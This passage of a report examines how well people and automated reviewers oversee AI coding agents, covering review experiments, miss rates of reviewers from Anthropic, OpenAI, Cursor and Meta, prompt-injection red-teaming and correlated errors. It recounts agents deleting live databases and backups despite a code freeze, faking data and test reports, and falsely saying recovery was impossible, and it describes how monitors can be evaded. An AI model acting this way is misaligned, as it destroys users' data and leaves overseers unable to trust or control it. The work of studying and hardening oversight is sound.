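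In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, but often it could not have exposed the fault. One program was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its work would reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

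The researchers tracked participants' eyes with glasses but found no gaze pattern that reliably revealed effective oversight. Across all participants, eyes paused less often per minute in tasks where people fixed the defect. People who fixed one defect and missed another showed the opposite pattern, with more pauses per minute when they fixed the defect. Time spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time making the repair.

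Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. People fixed 28 per cent of the defects in the first half of the study and 51 per cent in the second, after learning how their first three solutions had turned out. More of their checks in the second half addressed the task's actual requirements, though they were no more likely to make extra checks.

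A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

The programs were small and the errors were planted, and the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. Even so, the results show why a log of reviewers' activity is weak evidence that their review offers protection. A company can record that a developer opened a file and ran a test before approving a change, but not whether the test could have failed.

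### Warnings and questions that interrupt

People are even less likely to find a fault if an attacker is using the agent to deceive them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, participants chose the best candidate for a job, and hidden text in a CV altered the agent's ranking. In another, an AI travel agent inflated the price of one option to favour a competitor.

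Among people who saw a single notice about risks at the start, 8.6 per cent later said they had noticed something unusual or were unsure, and 2.7 per cent correctly described what had happened. The share who noticed something was 20 per cent with a reminder beside every response, and 25 per cent with an alert that stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain. Every task contained an attack, so the study did not measure how often people would have suspected an honest agent.

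The alerts helped most when people could easily check the output. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6 to 40 per cent for a badly written cover letter, but only from 8 to 15 per cent for the travel prices, which took more work to verify. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Many people who saw warnings but missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

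Knowledge of the subject may help people resist bad advice. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a computer with help from a chatbot that gave bad security advice in the last two of five tasks. Eight followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious when the advice contradicted what they already knew.

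Adding an explanation to an AI system's advice doesn't reliably make people more critical. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the advice. The system might hide its recommendation until the user has made a judgement, or ask why the recommendation could be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs have reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption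 can also increase mental load and worsen performance.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

For the booking site, the software could ask the developer which branches they expect to lose before it displays the agent's list of fourteen. A developer who had in mind a few old copies on their own machine would see the mismatch at once. Answering might take half a minute, which is reasonable before a deletion but far too long before a test run. The question would not have exposed the borrowed token, because the developer had no idea in advance which token the agent would use.

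## How well does a second AI model review an agent's actions?

Better prompts still need a person to read them, but three widely used coding agents can now send most approval decisions to a second AI model. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and its documentation page *Permission modes* describes it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewer called Auto-review. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turns its own reviewer on by default for new users.

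### One request in auto mode

Suppose the developer of the booking site had been using auto mode when the agent tried to delete the fourteen branches. Claude Code first checks the request against fixed rules, without using AI. If the developer has written a rule forbidding such deletions, the software blocks the command. If they have written a rule requiring approval, they get an ordinary permission prompt. Narrow allow rules still apply in auto mode, but the broadest ones do not. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review. Deleting branches on a shared server is neither of these, and this developer has no rule about it, so the request goes to the automated reviewer.

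Anthropic's reviewer has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the agent carries it out. If the filter blocks it, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Anthropic's configuration guide sets out which rules take priority in the reviewer's decision. Some rules, such as the built-in one against leaking data, block an action whatever the user wants. Others, such as those on destructive actions, don't block an action if an exception applies or the user has directly and specifically described it. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced overwrite of shared code, but "force-push this branch" does. The developer asked only for a clean-up, so the reviewer should refuse the deletion.

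The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. It might delete only the old copies on the developer's machine, or ask which branches to remove. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If the agent is running in a mode where nobody can answer, it ends the run.

### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's arguments

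The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, where prompt injections normally appear. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer doesn't see the instruction, but it sees the agent's attempt to send them, which is enough reason to refuse.

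Anthropic also varied what the reviewer saw. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because the record was longer and included the agent's own view of events. Showing the reviewer only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also led the reviewer to block actions the user had plainly asked for.

Removing so much also removes evidence the reviewer needs. In the booking site session, the reviewer would see the agent search the configuration files and then log in with a token, but not the login error or anything in the files showing that the token belonged to a colleague. Anthropic has since restored some context without restoring the agent's account of it. For example, the reviewer now gets the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the reviewer checks whether the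 destination is public before code leaves the machine.

Review is also harder when an agent delegates work to a helper agent. The first agent writes the helper's instructions, but in the helper's session they look like a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the first agent sends them, while the reviewer can still compare them with what the user said. It then checks the helper's actions before the results come back, in case a prompt injection took over the helper.

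### How OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers differ

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Cursor's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | An action that the fixed rules do not settle, other than reading or editing project files | A request to go outside the sandbox, or another action that would have needed a person's approval | An action that neither an allow rule nor the sandbox covers |
| What the reviewer can inspect | The user's messages, the tool calls and some facts about the repository | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their results; it can also look up missing facts | The action in context and the files in the workspace |
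| When a person comes in | After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks | When the agent stops to ask, or when the software interrupts it after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews | After some of the refusals |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees tool results and the main agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes both the tool results and the messages from what its reviewer sees. Including them gives OpenAI's reviewer more facts, but also more text that could mislead it. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes through review again, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

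Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides. For example, it can read a Python script before the agent runs it (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). A permission prompt often shows a person only the command, so a model that can read the file in a second has a clear advantage.

How much a reviewer should see may depend on what it has to judge. OpenAI found that a code-review model that could see the whole repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. That model had to judge whether the code was sound. A reviewer of an agent's actions also has to judge whether the user agreed to them, and a longer record can contain more things that look like agreement.

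All three companies want refusals to steer the agent without interrupting the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent performs 9,280 inside the sandbox, and Auto-review examines the other 720. It refuses seven, after which the agent finds a safer way in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. A person would answer three questions instead of 720. At Cursor, the reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and about 7 per cent of chats include at least one interruption.

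### What the developers measured

A low number of interruptions is useful only if the reviewer stops the right actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates.

| Reviewer | Test set | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% blocked |
| | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
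| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 0.9% blocked |
| | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

OpenAI's lower miss rate for overeager actions doesn't show that its reviewer is better, because its cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Synthetic cases may well be easier, since whoever writes them has a particular danger in mind. The 0.7 per cent figure covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8 per cent, though they say most of the additional misses were not serious.

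Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

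The figures for harmless actions have a different weakness. OpenAI measured how often its reviewer agreed with users who had approved an action. If some of those users approved by reflex, part of the 0.9 per cent of requests that the reviewer blocked may have been dangerous.

Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor built its tests but publish no miss rate. They reduced about 12 hours of internal sessions to 6,122 labelled actions and added synthetic cases involving secrets, production data and untrusted instructions. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

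#### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose again that one action in a thousand is dangerous, or ten in 10,000. The table uses Anthropic's March rates to compare the fast filter alone with both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% misses) | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Both stages (0.4% false alarms, 17% misses) | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

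The reasoning stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile if an extra accident does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so the stage is worthwhile if an accident would lose an afternoon's work, but perhaps not if it would lose a customer database.

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and the miss rate on 52 selected actions, so nobody has observed both rates in a single stream of work. The example also assumes that the ten dangerous actions resemble those 52.

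At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is effective, but the figure would be unsurprising even if every refusal were a mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal.

### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

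In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misread what the user had consented to. It read too much into vague requests, and it sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as standing permission for similar ones.

The difference between the two stages fits this explanation. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions, and the full process missed 17 per cent. The second stage examines only what the filter has flagged, so more than half of the final misses were actions that the reviewer first flagged and then allowed after further reasoning. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

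Models sometimes err in the opposite direction. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, cites research by Serdar and Mertayak in which models judging a proposed action wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. Auto mode's balance between these two errors is partly a design choice, because Anthropic added the second stage to reduce false alarms.

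An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised actions it examined and 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a refusal was almost unrelated to whether the user had authorised the action. The reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions it examined and 81.0 per cent overall, because some harmful changes were file edits, which it never examines.

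Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the workload was fundamentally different. They made every task ambiguous, while many real requests are clear. They also tested an early version of auto mode, whose reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default model is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer's rules and the context it receives. A better model may read the evidence more accurately, but it can't recover a preference that the user never expressed. If the developer has not said which branches are old, somebody has to ask. Yet Anthropic says auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which removes one of the simplest ways to find out what the user wants.

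### Later tests

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published results on deliberate attacks and on real use alongside the study with 1,053 testers.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of these unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, but this figure is less informative because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. Anthropic's announcement gives no new false-alarm rate, so the reviewer may also be blocking more harmless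 work. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot to develop methods for testing such reviewers.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The results include runs of each agent without its reviewer, so readers can separate the reviewer's contribution from the agent's own resistance.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
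|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so this test shows very little about auto mode's reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer made a much larger difference and stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although more still got through than with Claude. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and it tested both products with its own browser connection instead of the companies' versions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The ten runs of each scenario are not independent tests, and if they tend to turn out alike, no successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of about 4 per cent on similar scenarios.

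The comparison from real use covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

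This evidence comes closest to measuring what users care about, but it has a selection problem. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if the agent did just as much damage. Users also chose which mode to use, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The result fits the claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people ordinarily use it, but it can't establish how much safer.

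### The case for independent confirmation

Willison accepted that a reviewer is better than constant prompts, but he was less convinced by the results on prompt injection and asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to install a malicious package. He preferred finding ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

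Within three weeks, an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, got an agent in auto mode to run hostile code, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the command that would have done so. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's success rates of 60 to 80 per cent come from only five runs of each version. That is too few to estimate a rate, but a single success shows that the attack is possible. The attack was also not among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a reviewer will stop other attacks, because attackers can keep looking for one outside the set.

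The developers don't claim that their reviewers offer complete protection. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, and they add that it should not count as protection against a model deliberately hiding its intentions, because such a model could make its request look harmless. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action. When it announced the new default in August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

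The advice is sensible about the AI reviewer's limits but optimistic about how carefully people review. In Anthropic's own experiment, people refused only about one dangerous command in seven, so a user who switches to manual mode for an important deployment and then clicks through the prompts as usual may be less safe than with the AI reviewer. The developers' case for the AI reviewer holds when the alternative is habitual clicking, but not when it is careful review of a few important actions or a sandbox that keeps the agent away from the live system.

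### Meta's RADAR and the choice of easy cases

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that separates low-stakes code changes from high-stakes ones and decides which can go into use without a person reading them. Changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind.

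A change has to pass several checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that falls under financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure in Meta's live services, and only changes below a set risk level continue. A language model reads the code and can approve it only if every part falls into a listed safe category and the model's confidence is at least eight out of ten. If a change fails any check, it goes to a person.

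For one class of AI-written changes, RADAR also checks the track record of the prepared instructions that produced them. Those instructions must have caused few reversals, and no live failures in the previous 60 days. Approved changes from automated sources take effect only after a set period, which gives a person time to reject them.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Meta's developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused live failures at one fiftieth the rate.

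Those ratios compare changes that Meta selected as safe with all other changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not randomly assigned, so other differences could influence the results. Their description of the risk model suggests how large the effect of selection could be. In their example, the model flags the riskiest 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause failures. The remaining 90 per cent would then cause failures at about one thirteenth of the rate of the flagged group, even without any review by RADAR's language model. RADAR's selection is much stricter, usually keeping the safest half or fewer, and leaves the riskier changes in the comparison group. The gap is also much wider for live failures, which are mainly what the risk model predicts, than for reversals, as one would expect if selection explained much of the gap.

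Meta later relaxed the limit for some changes from the safest 25 per cent to the safest 50 per cent. Adams and colleagues report no decline in safety, but they give only overall rates, not separate rates for the periods before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

The results show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, which frees people to read the rest. They don't show that the language model reviews code better than a person, or even that it adds much once the other checks have removed the risky changes. Meta could find out by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the failures. Failures are so rare among these changes that the comparison would need a very large sample, but Meta has enough changes for that, with up to 25,000 reviews a day.

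## What gaps open when people rely on automated controls?

Once a sandbox, an automated reviewer and a set of tests are running, people reasonably stop checking much of what an agent does. A harmful action can then get through in five ways. It may take a route that no control covers. Several controls may share a blind spot and all miss it. People may check less carefully because something else is checking too. They may mistake a passed test for proof of safety. Or no one may take responsibility for the case because everyone assumes someone else is watching.

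### Actions that no control sees

In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox, so the automated reviewer didn't check them and its error rates don't apply to them. By default, the sandbox lets the agent change files only in a chosen folder and blocks network access, which is supposed to make review unnecessary. But that folder often holds the work the user cares about most, and an agent can overwrite a week of unsaved changes to the booking site without leaving the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without triggering a review.

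Users can weaken automated controls with a single setting. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found a configuration that always allowed the agent to start a second agent whose protections were switched off.

Weaknesses in existing guardrails contributed to 147 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands, which can read, change or delete the same files. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command, but many commands can have the same effect. A user who has set deletion to "blocked" may therefore have blocked only one way of deleting files. In 41, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work, which pushed users to switch it off, or left valuable files exposed inside its limits.

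#### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. In posts from 17 July quoted by TechTarget, he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a software test. By 18 July, according to SFist (2025), he was posting that the agent had deleted the app's live database.

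According to SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway. After some database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on the live data.

No technical control enforced the freeze, and SaaStr says that Replit's design made enforcement impossible. The preview version of the app, where the agent experimented, also shared a database with the live version, which Lemkin's team had not expected. The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. That was false, and SaaStr got the data back, but a user who believed the agent might not have tried.

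The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but it produced that text when asked to explain itself, so the text is poor evidence of the cause. Unfollowed instructions also contributed to 56 of the 290 reports of file misuse. In 38 of these, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its input. In 28, with some overlap, the software had removed the instruction from the model's input when it shortened a long session. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer receives.

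Replit has replaced the instruction with a technical control: each app now has a separate development database, and Replit states that the agent cannot modify the live one. But if the agent deletes a column from the development database, the live database still loses that column when the user publishes the app. The person who clicks "publish" therefore approves a change to live data, perhaps while thinking only about the app's new design.

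Keeping test data separate also requires the agent to know where the test data ends. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the test copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another.

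### Checks that fail on the same cases

Suppose two checks screen 1,000 dangerous actions, and each check alone would miss 10 per cent of them. The table compares checks whose errors are unrelated with checks that share blind spots, where the second misses 80 per cent of what the first missed.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| First check misses | 100 | 100 |
| Second check stops, out of those 100 | 90 | 20 |
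| Both checks miss | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |
| Second check would miss, if used alone | 100 | 100 |

Eight times as many dangerous actions get through in the right-hand column, where the checks share blind spots. A company that measured only each check's miss rate would not see this difference, because the rate is 10 per cent in both columns. With shared blind spots, the second check catches 880 of the 900 actions that the first has already stopped.

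More generally, if both checks miss a share *m* of dangerous actions and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.1, this gives 1 per cent when the correlation is 0 and 10 per cent when it is 1, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Recent measurements suggest that strong AI models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, about 6 per cent of dangerous actions would get past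 two checks, according to the formula above.

Adding judges helped less than it would have if they were independent. The researchers calculated that a panel of *n* judges is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between judges. A panel of ten, made from five smaller models with two styles of instruction each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. This measures how much statistical evidence the votes carry, not how often the majority is right. The judges were also comparing answers rather than blocking an agent's actions, so the correlation between two automated reviewers could be higher or lower.

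A second reviewer from another company may still make many of the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture had more similar errors. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that the developer made almost no difference among leading models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. Leading models shared far fewer errors with the small models (a correlation of 0.07). However, the small models were wrong much more often, and a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on their own.

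In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer found 56.7 per cent, but still missed more than two errors in five. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

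People and models share blind spots too. Anthropic's testers refused only 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer had allowed.

Protections can also fail together when one action can remove them all. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's first-hand account by lifeof_jer, describes a single request to the hosting provider that deleted both the data and the backups.

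### Less effort behind another check

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek and Manzey (2022) found it in pairs of people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person, who could see that the first rarely made mistakes, checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

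Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this also happens when people check work after a machine. Forty-two students looked for 96 defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board they uncovered. Some students worked alone, while others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first and saw its marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but left five unmarked in the last 80.

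Students working behind the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.23. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of the boards they uncovered, and both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that students behind the robot kept up the search routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

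If so, a company could not detect the problem by timing its reviewers or recording which files they open. But "loafing" may be the wrong word for people who searched as long as everyone else. Students who worked after the robot had seen 240 pictures with no unmarked defects, so the tendency to miss rare targets could explain part of the difference. The study is also small, and its reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

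Loafing doesn't appear in every experiment. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Performance did not differ, although people working with a robot tended to report the least effort. The partner's quality seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that past studies did not find loafing when people checked after a moderately reliable partner, and that people may even work harder after a poor one. Improving an automated reviewer may therefore weaken the human check that follows it.

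### When a passed check proves little

Agents usually test their work before reporting that they have finished. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how reliable those tests are. They ran ten agents on a set of command-line tasks and identified when the agent first had a complete solution in each run. They rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment, scored it with the official tests, and compared the score with the agent's own conclusion.

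The agents checked their solutions 99.53 per cent of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.65 per cent of cases. But the checks detected only 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of the ones detected. Passing a check was therefore weak evidence that a solution was correct, and only 51.52 per cent of the solutions that passed were.

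This is partly because so many first solutions were wrong. The averages roughly match a case where 31 of every 100 solutions are correct. About 28 of those pass the agent's check, along with about 27 of the 69 wrong ones. If 90 in 100 were correct, the same check would pass about 81 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones, so about 95 per cent of the solutions that passed would be correct. A developer can reasonably trust "all checks passed" after a routine change, but should give it much less weight after a task the agent often fails.

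These figures measure whether a solution works, which is only part of whether the agent behaved safely. The booking site's tests would still pass if the agent had deleted a colleague's branches, because no test checks for that. A clean security scan is limited in the same way, because it covers only the problems it was built to find.

### Alerts and agents that nobody watches

Before the US stock market opened on 1 August 2012, a computer system at the brokerage Knight Capital sent 97 emails about an error in its trading software, but nobody acted on them. Less than an hour and a half after the first email, the market opened and the software began sending millions of unwanted orders, which lost Knight more than $460 million.

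*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes the causes of a trading failure at Knight. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. Old code on that server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had controls on orders before they reached this software, but none that compared the orders the software sent out with those it had received.

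The emails went to a group of employees, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees noticed a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raise an alarm or stop new orders. Knight also had no procedure for supervisors to follow in a serious incident. The firm had information that could have prevented the loss, but no one was assigned to read it and stop the software.

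AI agents can produce many warnings about refused actions, failed logins and unfinished checks. A team may be more likely to miss these warnings if they go to a shared inbox and each member assumes that someone else will look.

The same assumption can arise between organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who governs the agents. When one organisation governs all of them, it can inspect and change the whole system. When several organisations work under agreed rules, none has direct control over the others' agents. On the open internet there is no central authority, and Reid and colleagues identify some risks that no existing body can handle.

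Suppose the booking site's agent accepts requests from travel companies' agents. One of them asks to move 40 reservations to another date, and the booking site's agent agrees. Both companies' reviewers see an ordinary request between a travel company and its supplier. The booking site assumes that the travel company has asked its customers, while the travel company assumes that the booking site will confirm with them. As a result, 40 people lose their holiday dates even though both reviewers worked as designed.

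The booking site could close this gap by confirming each change with the customer, even though it can't inspect the other company's agent. To close other gaps, the companies need to agree on who checks what, or who can stop both agents. Reid and colleagues offer a framework for finding such gaps but don't measure how often they cause harm.

### Do more layers still help?

Extra layers usually reduce harm, even when they overlap. In the example with shared blind spots, the second check still cuts the number of missed actions from 100 to 80. In the circuit-board experiment, people working alone found about 80 per cent of all defects. The robot marked about 95 per cent, and the students raised that to about 98 per cent if they kept its correct marks. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the agents' final solutions were on average 25.4 percentage points more accurate than their first complete ones.

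Repeated checks during a run can also help. On a difficult test set, OpenAI's reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1 per cent of runs, and OpenAI counted those runs as caught. In real use, though, the first rejection might come after the damage has been done.

A layer of protection is especially valuable if the agent can't reach it. Cross reports that on 4 November 2026, University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology, which blamed "my own carelessness". Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox, an online storage service, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. PocketOS also had backups, but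 its agent's request deleted them.

Adding a layer of review can still leave people worse off if it makes them less careful. Suppose a careful person working alone misses 5 per cent of dangerous actions. The company adds an automated reviewer that misses 10 per cent, and the person relaxes and now misses 80 per cent of the dangerous actions the reviewer allows. Together they miss 8 per cent, more than the person did alone. The same reviewer would be a large improvement for someone who was already approving nearly everything, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

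### How can an organisation find its gaps?

When an organisation tests the whole system at once, a strong control can mask the failures of a weak one. It can instead run the same dangerous test actions through each control separately and record which actions each control misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that AI judges share.

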